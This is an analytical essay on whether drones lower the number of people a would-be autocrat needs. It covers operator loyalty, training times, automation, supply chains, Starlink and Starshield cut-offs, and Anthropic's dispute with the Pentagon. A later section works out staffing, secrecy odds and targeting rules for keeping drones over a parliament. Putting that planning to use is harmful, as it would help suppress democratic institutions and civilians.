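Separate command lines reduce the number of officers who could block an order. Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces (USF), said in the Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says* that Russia has put its drone forces under a deputy chief of the General Staff. He doubted that Russia could command them remotely and centrally, though he expected the change to bring them more money and equipment. Ukraine's brigade drone crews remain outside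 the USF's command.

Distance might make operators more obedient as well. A soldier facing a crowd can hear people pleading with him and see whether the soldiers beside him are lowering their rifles, while a drone crew may be alone in a cellar several kilometres away. One 25-year-old Australian operator told The Times that he felt nothing after his first kill, and compared it to crashing a toy into someone. But he was a volunteer describing the death of an enemy soldier, so his reaction is weak evidence of how a pilot would feel about killing his neighbours. Pilots also watch their targets up close on video, and a plotter could hardly cut crews off from the news, since they need data links to work.

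### Brovdi and the protests of July 2026

Soldiers might also follow a commander they admire. Robert Brovdi was a wealthy grain trader with no military background when Russia invaded in 2022, according to AFP's *From grain trader to drone chief* (2026). He volunteered, founded a drone unit called Madyar's Birds after his call sign, and took over the USF from a career officer in June 2025. He is popular in Ukraine and has hundreds of thousands of followers on social media, where he posts videos of strikes with mocking captions. In July 2026 he named six USF commanders, including himself, three of whom had led the 414th Brigade or one of its battalions, according to Censor.NET's *Magyar responds to reports of "reprisals" against military personnel* (2026).

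Nothing in these accounts suggests that Brovdi wants to use his following against the government, though a commander's popularity does make his force easier for him to use. It also makes the force harder for others to misuse, since a president who tried to do so with the USF would have to persuade Brovdi, or replace him and risk angering his troops.

Drone soldiers have shown political opinions of their own. In July 2026, Zelenskyy dismissed his defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had championed drones and military reform. Serving soldiers joined the thousands who protested in Kyiv. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Why Ukraine's soldiers and veterans are so angry at Zelensky's dismissal*, one of them, a 37-year-old from a drone unit, said the army had rejected almost twenty of his transfer requests before Fedorov's reforms gave him a way to move. Within a week, Zelenskyy had also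 replaced the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, the target of much of the anger, according to AP's *How protests over a popular minister's firing sparked Ukraine's sudden military reset* (2026).

During the protests, the military medic Alina Mykhailova alleged that commanders were pressuring soldiers who supported the protesters. Brovdi replied that the USF tolerated no reprisals. He promised to find out who in the force's medical service had asked about a former USF soldier seen at a rally, and said his troops were not the kind to stay silent under pressure.

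A president who had watched these protests could not take the obedience of drone crews for granted. But soldiers and veterans from other parts of the army protested too, so the episode doesn't show that operators are more or less independent than infantrymen. Reporters at the protests also met only the people who came. Kyiv Post and Matlack and Gill interviewed many people about how Ukraine trains its operators, but neither measured operators' political loyalty or compared it with other soldiers'. Without such a comparison, claims that specialists are more or less loyal than other soldiers rest on analogy and anecdote.

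### What scarce skills are worth

Operators who are hard to replace can demand more for their cooperation. According to Matlack and Gill, a Ukrainian recruit starts with 51 days of general military training. Drone training at one army centre then takes 39 days for the Mavic, a small Chinese drone, 40 to 45 days for the Vampir bomber and almost two months for FPV drones. Kyiv Post reports that in the 4th Heavy Brigade, an average new pilot then flies under supervision for about three months before he can carry out most missions alone. A civilian therefore needs more than six months to become a dependable FPV pilot. A fighter pilot needs far longer, but six months is still too long for a president who wants to replace his operators before parliament meets.

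Ukraine trained more than 5,000 drone operators in 2025, according to a defence ministry figure in Militarnyi's *More than 5,000 UAV Operators Trained for Ukrainian Defense Forces*. The ministry credited its new network of certified schools, and the figure probably leaves out much of the training elsewhere. Skyfall, a drone manufacturer, says its schools alone have trained more than 20,000 operators since 2023, though some were pilots learning to fly a new model.

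The USF has roughly 5,000 pilots. If a tenth of them refused an order, replacing them would take about five weeks at the rate the ministry gives, and the army could fill the gaps sooner with pilots from other units. If they all refused, replacing them would take a year at that rate, and the new pilots would still lack experience. Operators therefore have far more bargaining power when they refuse together than when they refuse one at a time.

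Even a united group of specialists can lose. In 1981, about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike, and President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and controllers who had not joined the strike kept a reduced number of flights going while the government trained replacements. A ruler with a reserve of trained people can also replace specialists who refuse to work, if he can manage with a smaller force until new ones are trained.

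Some people in Ukraine have gained privileges because their skills are scarce. The defence ministry exempts instructors at certain volunteer organisations from mobilisation if the organisations train a set number of soldiers, according to Matlack and Gill. Serving operators are in a weaker position because they can't resign. The drone soldier with almost twenty rejected transfer requests could not choose his unit despite his valuable skill.

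Operators would have less bargaining power at home than at the front. The pilots who hunt Russian drone crews have to fly a 15-kilogram drone between trees, through a gap in a net and into a bunker. Attacking an unarmed person on an open street, with no jamming, takes much less skill, so if a pilot refused, a president could use a mediocre one instead. Basic piloting skills may also soon be common. Russia aims to train 1.5 million drone operators by 2030, according to Matlack and Gill.

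### Rubikon's losses

A small force is also vulnerable to an enemy that sets out to kill its members. Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, created Rubikon in August 2024, and it grew to about 5,000 people. It concentrated on supply routes and on Ukrainian drone pilots, whom it traced by their radio signals to cellars and tree lines. A pilot quoted in Večernji list's *Imaju oko 5.000 ljudi i ogromne financijske resurse*, which relays a Financial Times report, said that pilots were much harder to replace than drones. Rubikon had enough people to change crews every five hours, while a soldier in a small Ukrainian unit near Pokrovsk said his unit had too few to rotate regularly. HuffPost's *Ucrania fulmina el peligroso centro secreto ruso de drones* repeats a claim that one Ukrainian brigade lost 70% of its drone operators to Rubikon in a week. The article does not name the brigade, so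 the claim is hard to check.

By August 2025, Ukraine was hunting Rubikon's operators in return. Lieutenant Yurii Butusov, whose platoon does this work, told The Times that destroying equipment could set the Russians back ten days, but that training a new pilot was slow and expensive. ISW's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) concludes that the campaign had greatly reduced Rubikon's effectiveness by early 2026.

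The killings are only part of the explanation. ISW also thinks that Rubikon expanded too fast, which probably lowered the quality of its recruits and training. Russia's efforts to recruit university students for its drone forces suggest that it was short of skilled people. Russian forces also lost access to the Starlink satellite network in February 2026, which made it harder for drone teams to communicate. Still, expansion would be a problem for any controller who wanted a hand-picked force, because the more people he needs, the less selective he can be about their skill or loyalty.

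Russia withdrew Rubikon units from northern Donetsk region in September 2026 after heavy losses, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian forces strike elite Russian 'Rubicon' drone unit in occupied territory*. In early November, Ukraine struck a Rubikon base in occupied Berdiansk and said the organisation had lost specialists who trained other operators. Later that month, Ukraine reported another strike in the city that may have killed more than 30 people and injured up to 70, though Kyiv Independent could not verify this (*'Over 30 killed' — Ukraine hits Russia's elite 'Rubicon' drone unit base*). A hundred casualties would be 2% of Rubikon's 5,000 people, though such a loss would not be unusual for the Russian army as a whole.

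Syrskyi said that Ukraine hit nearly 10,000 Russian drone operators' positions in May 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's drone output grew 12.7% month-on-month, but chief commander says don't relax*. A hit on a position may destroy only an antenna or an empty dugout. If every hit had killed or wounded a crew of three, Russia would have lost nearly 30,000 operators in a month, more than a quarter of the 114,000 drone personnel that Brovdi attributed to it at the start of May, so most hits must have done less damage.

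Russia has also found replacements outside its recruiting offices. Syrskyi said Russia had recruited only 14,500 people on contract for its drone units since New Year, about a fifth of its plan. Yet Brovdi estimated that those units had grown by 28,000 people by 1 May. If both figures are right, at least 13,500 people must have come from elsewhere, most likely other parts of the army. A controller who had dismissed his mass army because drones made it unnecessary would have no such reserve when his operators died or refused.

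## How many operators can automation replace?

A controller who can't find enough willing operators could try to manage with fewer, and three kinds of automation might help. Terminal guidance takes over the last part of a flight, multi-drone control lets one person supervise several drones, and autonomous targeting lets a drone find and choose a target by itself. In late 2026, Ukrainian crews regularly used terminal guidance and a few units used multi-drone control. Russia had probably sent at least one model with autonomous targeting into combat.

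### Terminal guidance

A pilot using terminal guidance flies the drone towards the target as usual, then marks the target on the video. A small computer on the drone tracks it and steers towards it, so the attack can continue if jamming or a hill cuts the radio link. The software compares the camera's picture with stored examples and adjusts the motors or control surfaces, according to Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reported in March 2025 that the software could lock on from an average of 1 kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres.

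CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and manufacturers and reported that autonomous navigation, which includes this final approach, raised the success rate of strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. Crews could often hit a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. These are estimates, and nobody seems to have tested them by sending both kinds of drone against similar targets. Shield AI, an American company that charges about $1,000 per drone for its software, makes an even larger claim in 45eNord.ca's *Le clone de drone Kamikaze Shahed-136 de l'armée américaine obtient la capacité* (2026). Its president says that one in ten attack drones used to hit their targets in Ukraine and that all ten do with the software, but a perfect record is hard to believe.

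Jajcay's statistics suggest that CSIS's range is plausible but optimistic. If terminal guidance had saved every drone his team lost to jamming, the team's success rate would have risen from 43% to 74%. The actual rate would have been lower, because some drones lose their link before the pilot has seen the target.

Automation saves labour mostly by reducing the number of drones launched for each hit. It also reduces the skill a pilot needs. CSIS says soldiers can learn the autonomous modes in 30 minutes to a day, which would make it much easier for a president to replace pilots who refuse orders. But the FPV course that Matlack and Gill described in 2026 still took almost two months, so the army evidently still wants pilots who can fly without help. A reconnaissance crew still has to find the target, and people have to arm, launch and repair the drone. Another expert quoted by UNN expects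 operators to remain necessary in the medium term, because a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone could make an error on the way and endanger civilians or friendly troops.

In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with such software, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built that year. Use has grown since. Molloy's study for the Australian Army, *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, describes terminal guidance and fibre-optic cable as the two main improvements makers have added to FPV drones to defeat jamming. An expert told UNN in September 2026 that he saw signs of AI in practically every video of Ukrainian long-range strikes on Russian supplies. But units choose which videos to publish, and neither source gives the share of all drones that carry the software. Fibre-optic drones still need a pilot for the whole flight.

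### One person, several drones

With multi-drone control, the operator marks an area on a map and software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly there without satellite navigation. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only for the last few minutes, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026). The Da Vinci Wolves, an assault battalion, were among the first to use the system regularly, and they used it to carry cargo. The ministry says their deliveries doubled within a month, but it doesn't say how many drones each operator handled or whether the battalion also got more drones.

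Attack units have similar systems. Pasika, from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, sends FPV drones to circle over an area until the operator tells them to strike targets he has identified. In The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a National Guard operator said it had worked well against massed Russian assaults, which might have moved too fast for crews to stop with individual drones. Swarmer, another Ukrainian company, reportedly had its first success in September 2025, when one operator used a scout drone to find a target and two bombers attacked it automatically. The company says it has tested groups of up to 25 drones.

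The largest ratio reported for a combat unit is five drones to one operator. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, describes how Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian National Guard unit, has one pilot control a whole bombing raid to save manpower. Swarmer's three-drone attack is the largest with an account of what each drone did, so three drones per operator is a safer assumption than five until more is known about how often Lasar's Group flies this way. Swarmer's test with 25 drones shows what its software can coordinate, but not that one person can supervise 25 drones under fire.

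The final approach limits how many drones one pilot can handle. Suppose a flight takes 15 minutes and the pilot must fly the last three by hand. One pilot can then handle at most five drones, and only if they arrive exactly three minutes apart. If terminal guidance takes over the final approach, the limit is how quickly the pilot can examine and approve targets. Automating both the earlier part of the flight and the final approach therefore replaces more pilots than automating either alone.

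Automation reduces the work of pilots much more than that of other workers. The Straits Times estimates that even the smallest drone can require up to six people to control and maintain it. If one pilot flies five drones, someone still has to mount five explosive charges, replace faulty receivers and move the drones to the launch site.

Attacks without infantry can also use more operators than they appear to. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but CSIS notes that people controlled the robots remotely. In 2026, President Zelenskyy announced that Ukraine had for the first time captured a position using only robots and drones. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* warns that "unmanned" doesn't mean "autonomous". Such operations save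 soldiers' lives, but they may move people further from the front rather than reduce the number needed.

### Drones that choose their own targets

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The best-documented candidate is the V2U, a Russian attack drone. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concludes that Russia has "likely" used it autonomously in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found a computer powerful enough to recognise targets but none of the parts an operator would need to control the drone in flight. The drones also appeared to choose targets independently and fly in coordinated groups.

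V2U drones recognise one another by the colours of their wings, according to The Straits Times. A red drone might attack the most important target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone's camera shows that the red one has missed, the orange drone attacks the red one's target instead. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may move ahead out of turn, and those behind will follow it. This method needs no radio link that an enemy could jam, but an error can spread through the group.

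The missing radio is good evidence that nobody steers a V2U after launch. It is weaker evidence of how well the drone can tell a soldier from a civilian, and Bondar reports that Russia has kept using V2Us despite civilian casualties. Ukraine may have used drones this autonomous even earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Kasapoglu reports in *Ukraine Military Situation Report* that pro-Kremlin outlets claim Russia has drones that recognise military uniforms. These outlets have an obvious reason to exaggerate.

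Autonomous targeting replaces the pilot and the navigator, and sometimes the reconnaissance crew. People still have to decide where to send the drones and what they may attack, and War on the Rocks predicts that people will keep setting mission goals for the next few years. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law still hopes to automate take-off and landing, among other tasks, according to Mediafax's *Schimbare istorică*. The army also needs people to collect and check new images for the software as the enemy changes its camouflage.

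Automation could save even more labour at the command post. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system, even if it stays on the ground. According to CSIS's earlier study, AI already replaces 99% of human labour in analysing sound and text for intelligence. If software could also monitor the reconnaissance video and assign the strikes, it would replace people who are missed when only pilots are counted.

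### Swarm programmes in late 2026

In a swarm, drones share information and divide the work among themselves. In February 2025, Mykhailo Fedorov said a dozen Ukrainian companies were developing swarms, and the government intended to have the first in service by the end of the year. In May 2026, the head of Ukraine's military AI centre said that swarms were still "in the test phase", according to blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026). A deputy commander-in-chief expected mass use "in the coming years". Swarmer's chief executive says that his company's technology has been used in combat since April 2024, but that people still choose the targets. These statements are compatible if Swarmer counts three drones as a swarm and the officials mean hundreds.

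The United States has a cheap attack drone in service, but its plan to use these drones in swarms was still at the demonstration stage. It first used the $35,000 drone, called LUCAS, against Iran in the campaign that began on 28 February 2026. In May, the Pentagon chose Shield AI (2026) to add software that lets LUCAS drones coordinate. The company promised a demonstration that autumn in which one operator would command a swarm while people kept control of strike decisions. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that even in a major war, the United States could not quickly mass-produce autonomous drones or reorganise its forces to use them well.

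In 2021, the manufacturer Kronshtadt presented Russia's most ambitious swarm, in which a large drone would command up to ten smaller ones and reassign their tasks in flight. By 2024, the large drone was still in development, and by August 2025 observers expected the company to go bankrupt. Bondar found no public evidence that Russia had used this kind of swarm, and Ukrainian soldiers could not confirm its use. Russia usually tries out unfinished weapons at the front, so the lack of confirmed use is fairly good evidence that the system doesn't work yet. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, wrote in August 2025 that Russian and Ukrainian systems still relied mainly on operators, despite Russian claims of full autonomy.

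China has shown its swarms mainly in demonstrations. In 2020, a state-owned electronics company released footage of a truck launching dozens of small attack drones from tubes. The footage shows that China can get many drones into the air quickly, but it doesn't show how many people supervise them or how they would perform against jamming and gunfire.

### The labour needed for a strike

The number of operators an army needs depends on three quantities:

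operators needed = strikes wanted per day × sorties per hit ÷ sorties one operator can fly or supervise per day

The USF flew more than 100,000 sorties and hit 33,107 targets between 1 and 15 November 2026, according to its commander's figures in UNN's *An impressive figure* (2026). This is about three sorties per hit, or 6,667 sorties and 2,207 hits a day. The sorties include reconnaissance, so the USF needed fewer than three attack sorties per hit (1.8 if, for example, 40% of the flights were reconnaissance). It flew about ten sorties of all kinds for each of the 10,053 Russian soldiers it claims to have killed or wounded.

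The USF does not say how many sorties an operator flies. If each flies five a day, the formula gives these numbers of operators on duty:

| Case | Sorties per hit | Sorties per operator per day | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 3 | 5 | 1,330 |
| The hit rate doubles | 1.5 | 5 | 670 |
| The hit rate doubles and each operator supervises five drones | 1.5 | 25 | 130 |

The two improvements together cut the number of operators by 90%, but the number of people at the launch sites falls less. Suppose every sortie is a strike and each operator initially works with a navigator and a sapper, so that 1,330 crews have about 4,000 people. After both improvements, there are 130 operators and perhaps 130 navigators. They still launch 3,333 drones a day, so if each sapper prepares five a day, the army needs 670 sappers. That makes about 930 people in total, a reduction of 77%. A sapper who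 no longer has to wait for one pilot could probably prepare more than five drones a day, which would reduce the total further.

CSIS's interviewees described a larger improvement in the hit rate, roughly fivefold. The USF already gets one hit from every three sorties, so it could at most triple its hit rate unless more of its bombers hit several targets in one flight.

Better defences could also cancel some of the gain. According to UA.News, Ukraine's General Staff says its forces stopped 7,225 of the 7,947 Molniya and Lancet attack drones that Russia launched between 29 October and 4 November. If so, Russia launched about 11 drones for each one that got through. Terminal guidance helps a drone survive jamming, but it doesn't protect the drone from interceptor drones or soldiers with shotguns.

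### Why armies keep adding operators

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because they made steam power worth using for more purposes. Something similar has happened with drones. If each operator becomes twice as productive but the army wants three times as many hits, it needs 50% more operators.

Molloy reports that Ukraine's monthly use of drones rose from about 10,000 in 2024 to more than 200,000 in 2025. The 2024 figure is probably too low, since Ukraine built nearly two million drones that year, or about 160,000 a month. Her figures for long-range drones are more convincing. Ukraine launched 110 of them in January 2024 and about 7,000 a month by March 2026, even though these drones can already fly most of their route without a pilot.

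Commanders have good reason to use automation to get more hits rather than to cut operators, because another hit may save their own infantry, while cutting an operator saves only a salary. Schmidt and a co-author (2025) write that a unit's strength now depends on how many skilled operators it has. Schmidt, a former head of Google, invests in companies that supply drones to Ukraine. If they are right, software that makes operators more effective is a reason to train more of them, and both armies plan to enlarge their drone forces. Ukraine wants automation partly because it is short of soldiers, but so far it has mostly used automation to do more with the people it has.

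This could reverse if armies ran out of useful targets. When few Russian soldiers remain in the open, doubling the number of sorties no longer doubles the number of hits, and commanders might send some operators back to the infantry. A shortage of drones could have the same effect. An army with a fixed supply of 6,667 drones a day would need only a fifth as many operators if each supervised five drones. A higher hit rate alone would not reduce the number of operators, because they would still have 6,667 drones to fly. Peace would also reduce the number of strikes an army wants, although the army might keep its operators in reserve.

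### A controller with modest aims

A controller who doesn't want ever more strikes can use every improvement in automation to employ fewer people. A president who wants to keep parliament from meeting, for example, may never need more than a few strikes a day. He has to keep drones over the building at all hours, so the number of operators he needs depends on how many drones he wants in the air.

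Suppose a leader wants to keep ten drones over one place day and night for several weeks. If each drone needs its own pilot and pilots work 40 hours a week, he needs 42 pilots. If each pilot supervises five drones, he needs nine. A drone that stays up for half an hour needs a new battery 48 times a day, so his ground crew must prepare 20 flights an hour. At five minutes per flight, this takes two people at a time, or nine people working 40-hour weeks. Having each pilot supervise five drones reduces his force from 51 people to 18. If he has to tell all of them his plan and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, his chance of keeping it secret rises from 60% to 83%.

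He would also get more hits per sortie than an army does, because people walking to parliament usually have no jammers and his drones would have only a short distance to fly. He could use multi-drone control years before armies had enough of it to shrink their forces, because he needs only one working system instead of thousands.

Autonomous targeting would help a leader less if he wanted to attack particular people. Software that recognises a Russian tank can't distinguish the organiser of a march from someone on the way to work. Soldiers in the garrison outside the city wear the same uniform as the troops who support him, and probably drive the same vehicles. He could instead order the drones to attack anyone who approached parliament, which requires much less judgement, but somebody would have to switch them off whenever his own guards changed shifts.

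## Who besides the operators must cooperate for the drones to fly?

In the last example, automation let 18 people keep ten drones over one place day and night. Those 18 would still need other people to build and deliver the drones, supply explosives and keep the data links working. A count of pilots therefore understates how many people a controller depends on. But a few of these other people can ground thousands of drones at once, even if the pilots want to fly.

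### From the launch site back to the factory

Besides the others who take part in the strike, an FPV pilot depends on technicians who repair radios and cameras and on drivers who deliver drones and batteries. If about 5,000 of the USF's 15,000 people are pilots, roughly 10,000 others support them, though some of them are navigators and sappers in the strike crews.

Replacing the drivers with machines doesn't necessarily save labour. Ukraine's ground robots carried out more than 12,500 missions in May 2026, mostly taking supplies to the front and bringing back the wounded, according to ArmyInform's *Ukraine holds 1.5-to-1 FPV drone advantage over Russia*. The blogger Vernon says in *Fighting for Survival* that one robot can take several operators and may last only five or six trips. At that rate, May's missions would have used up more than 2,000 robots. Armies accept this because driving a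 truck near the front has become so dangerous, but a president moving supplies within his own capital could use a van.

The drones come from a large and scattered industry. Ukraine built about 2.2 million in 2024 and expected to build more than 4.5 million in 2025, according to OSW, and ArmyInform gives an estimate of seven million for 2026. OSW counts 463 new aircraft companies between the start of 2022 and April 2025. That category includes makers of crewed aircraft, and some may never have delivered a drone, but Vernon describes dozens of FPV manufacturers. Volunteers also assemble drones in home workshops.

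Because so many companies make drones, one that refuses to supply the army has little power. If 50 companies of equal size supplied all the drones and one stopped, the army would lose 2% of its supply until the others expanded. Officials who approve purchases have more influence. New certification rules that Ukraine introduced in December 2024 delayed urgently needed drones from many makers at once. The defence ministry's online ordering system launched in June 2025 with only about a dozen authorised manufacturers.

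Further up the supply chain, Ukraine's small drones depend heavily on China. China made 98% of the drones under 7 kilograms that Ukraine imported in 2024, or nearly 600,000, but less than a tenth of those over 25 kilograms. Ukrainian factories also rely on Chinese motors, batteries and electronics, and about 90% of the fibre-optic cable available for drones is Chinese.

The Chinese government could therefore disrupt Ukraine's drone supply far more than any Ukrainian manufacturer could, though it might find it hard to cut off Ukraine alone. Zelenskyy said in May 2025 that China had stopped delivering drones to Ukraine and the European Union, but OSW found no sign of this in customs data. Most of the Chinese goods reach Ukraine through third countries, especially Poland, whose drone exports to Ukraine rose from €139 million in 2023 to €482 million in 2024. OSW thinks an embargo on Ukraine alone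 would have limited effect and an embargo on everyone is unlikely. Even a complete embargo would leave Ukraine with the motors and batteries it had already bought.

### How Russia lost Starlink

A company that runs a communications network can cut off one customer while still serving others. Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, is hard to jam and fast enough to carry a drone's video. SpaceX has never officially sold it in Russia. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Russian troops obtained terminals through other countries and registered them to front men. At the end of 2025, they began attaching the terminals to drones that could hit targets up to 80 kilometres behind the front. *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026) reports that one such drone circled over Kyiv for several hours on 26 January 2026.

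Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, asked SpaceX to block Russian access to Starlink. Ukraine first limited how fast a terminal could move and still work, and then introduced a "whitelist" of approved terminals. Ukraine's government compiles the list, and SpaceX blocks every terminal in the country that isn't on it. Civilians register their terminals at post offices and service centres. Soldiers register theirs through a secure channel in Delta, which also records drone hits, according to UNN's *Ukraine launches Starlink "whitelist" in response to Russian use of terminals*.

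The rules took effect on 2 February, and SpaceX cut off the unregistered terminals on 5 February, according to OSW (2026). Ukraine made the decision, but only SpaceX could carry it out. Neither needed any Russian soldier to cooperate, and the Russian drone crews were as willing to fly as before.

Ukrainian accounts differ on how much the loss of Starlink affected Russian forces. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Fedorov, called it a catastrophe for Russia and said assaults had halted in many areas (Kent, Vlasova and colleagues, 2026, *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine*). In Kyiv Independent's *Starlink 'catastrophe' for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line*, a deputy battalion commander said assaults had slowed but not stopped, and the chief of staff of Ukraine's Azov Corps had noticed no change. Because Beskrestnov was responsible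 for the whitelist, the officers at the front are probably better witnesses to its first effects.

The effect may have grown over the following days. A source in the General Staff reported fewer attacks in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). Two weeks after the cut-off, The Star's *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026) described some evidence of a forced Russian retreat east of Zaporizhzhia. None of these accounts separates the loss of Starlink from other reasons an attack might slow down.

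Russian troops went back to older equipment for several days. By 9 February, Beskrestnov was reporting mass deliveries of Russia's own satellite terminals. Thubron writes in *Russian forces thrown into communications chaos after Starlink cutoff* that other substitutes included fibre-optic lines, wifi bridges and digital radio modems, but none were as fast or convenient. According to RazomUA's *Russia Copies SBU Structure of AFU and Recruits Army of Drone Operators*, Brovdi expected Russia to have an alternative network along the entire front within a year.

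Russia also looked for people in Ukraine who would register terminals in their own names. Khimich reports that one Russian agent registered more than 1,000. One dishonest person could therefore reconnect part of an army that a few people had disconnected with the whitelist.

### American limits on Ukraine's drones

Ukraine had the same weakness. Its military uses Starshield, SpaceX's version of Starlink for governments, which the US Department of Defense manages. Germany reportedly pays for the service, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). On 14 October 2026, Starshield terminals on Ukrainian drones began losing their connection when the drones flew above a certain speed. The limit changed over the next two days, from as little as 60 km/h to about 160 km/h, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026).

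Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that the order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside the White House, according to Military Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). At the time, Washington was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. President Donald Trump denied that he or Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, was responsible. Musk said that the US government owns and controls Starshield, so any limits are up to the military and ultimately the president.

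If the order was meant to protect refineries, it restricted the wrong drones. Ukraine doesn't use Starlink for long-range attacks on refineries, according to Cybernews' *Who cut Ukraine's Starshield access, disrupting drone defense?*. The limits instead affected mid-range strikes and the drones that intercept Russian attack drones. The order could still have served as a threat of harsher measures.

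Hallas (2026) reports in *Starshield systems unlocked in Ukraine after military restrictions* that SpaceX's service was back to normal by 24 October. A limit of 161 km/h returned less than three weeks later, according to Zoria (2026) in *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links*. A Ukrainian official claimed that by the third day the limit was ruining every interception mission. SpaceX replied that it had changed nothing, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Обмеження в роботі Starshield призвели до зриву 100% українських місій*.

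Ukraine's new defence minister, Yevhenii Khmara, said the trouble began when a terminal crossed the front line into Russian-occupied territory. Zelenskyy said daily tests in several areas confirmed this, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Міноборони працює з американською стороною для зняття обмежень швидкості Starshield*. A deliberate limit seems more likely than not, because a technical fault is unlikely to follow a front line so closely. It is much less clear who ordered the limit. The Pentagon's inspector general had already declined to investigate the October disruption, which he considered a contractual matter, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026).

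In late November, two Ukrainian military sources described very heavy drone losses on some missions over occupied territory and the cancellation of others, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*. Whoever imposed the Starshield speed limit could decide where Ukrainian crews could fight without needing the crews' cooperation. But the limit could only stop the drones, and whoever imposed it would still have needed the crews to attack anything with them.

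The power to stop drones also depends on the type of drone. Vernon thinks operators could hardly control heavy bombers, ground robots or many mid-range drones without Starlink or something like it. Ordinary FPV drones use a direct radio link or a cable. A drone battalion told Militarnyi in October that its situation was complex but under control, because it had expected a day without Starlink and had other systems. A president whose crews sit a few streets from parliament could manage without satellites, so SpaceX could do little to stop him.

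### A supplier that refused

The American AI company Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million for its AI model, Claude. In early 2026 the company refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted that it must be allowed to make any lawful use of technology it had bought.

On 27 February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries, and required military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful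 Retaliation*.

The government won a separate case under a different rule. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in military work. The majority held that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

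Within hours of the government's action in February, Anthropic's competitor OpenAI announced an agreement to provide models for the Pentagon's classified network. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, so the Pentagon may not have gotten everything it had asked Anthropic for.

Anthropic was therefore able to refuse, but this probably didn't deprive the Pentagon of much, because other companies make similar models. SpaceX would be far harder to replace. The dispute is only indirect evidence about drones, since it concerned what the Pentagon might do with Claude and not a drone force that already relied on it. The appeals court's reasoning may matter more in the long run, because if a supplier's ability to restrict its product is enough reason to exclude that supplier, a government can choose compliant suppliers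 years before it gives an order that others would refuse.

### How long a force could fight on its stocks

Once a drone is in a depot, its maker can no longer refuse to build it. Whoever controls the force needs reconnaissance crews, sappers, technicians, drivers and network staff every day, but can use the past work of factory employees, Chinese battery makers and flying instructors for as long as it lasts. Software developers are in between, because their programs keep running if they quit but become less useful as the enemy changes its jamming and camouflage.

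A stock of drones lasts for the number of drones in it divided by how many the force uses up each day. Ukraine classifies most of its drone purchases, and the size of its stocks isn't public, so the table shows how long two hypothetical stocks would last. For the USF, the table uses the early November 2026 rate of 6,667 sorties a day and assumes that 60% of them use up a drone. The last row is for a president who wants ten hits a day and needs three drones for each hit.

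| Force | Drones used up per day | 10,000 drones last | 100,000 drones last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Ukraine, at 7 million a year | 19,200 | half a day | 5 days |
| The USF in November 2026 | 4,000 | 2.5 days | 25 days |
| One brigade, at 2,500 a month | 83 | 4 months | over 3 years |
| A president, at ten hits a day | 30 | 11 months | 9 years |

Ukraine builds about 580,000 drones a month. A reserve of that size would last all its forces a month if they used drones as fast as factories built them. It would last the USF alone almost five months. Ukraine probably has much less than that in reserve. OSW reported in 2025 that a brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month but needed about 2,500, and commanders that short of drones are unlikely to have left many in storage.

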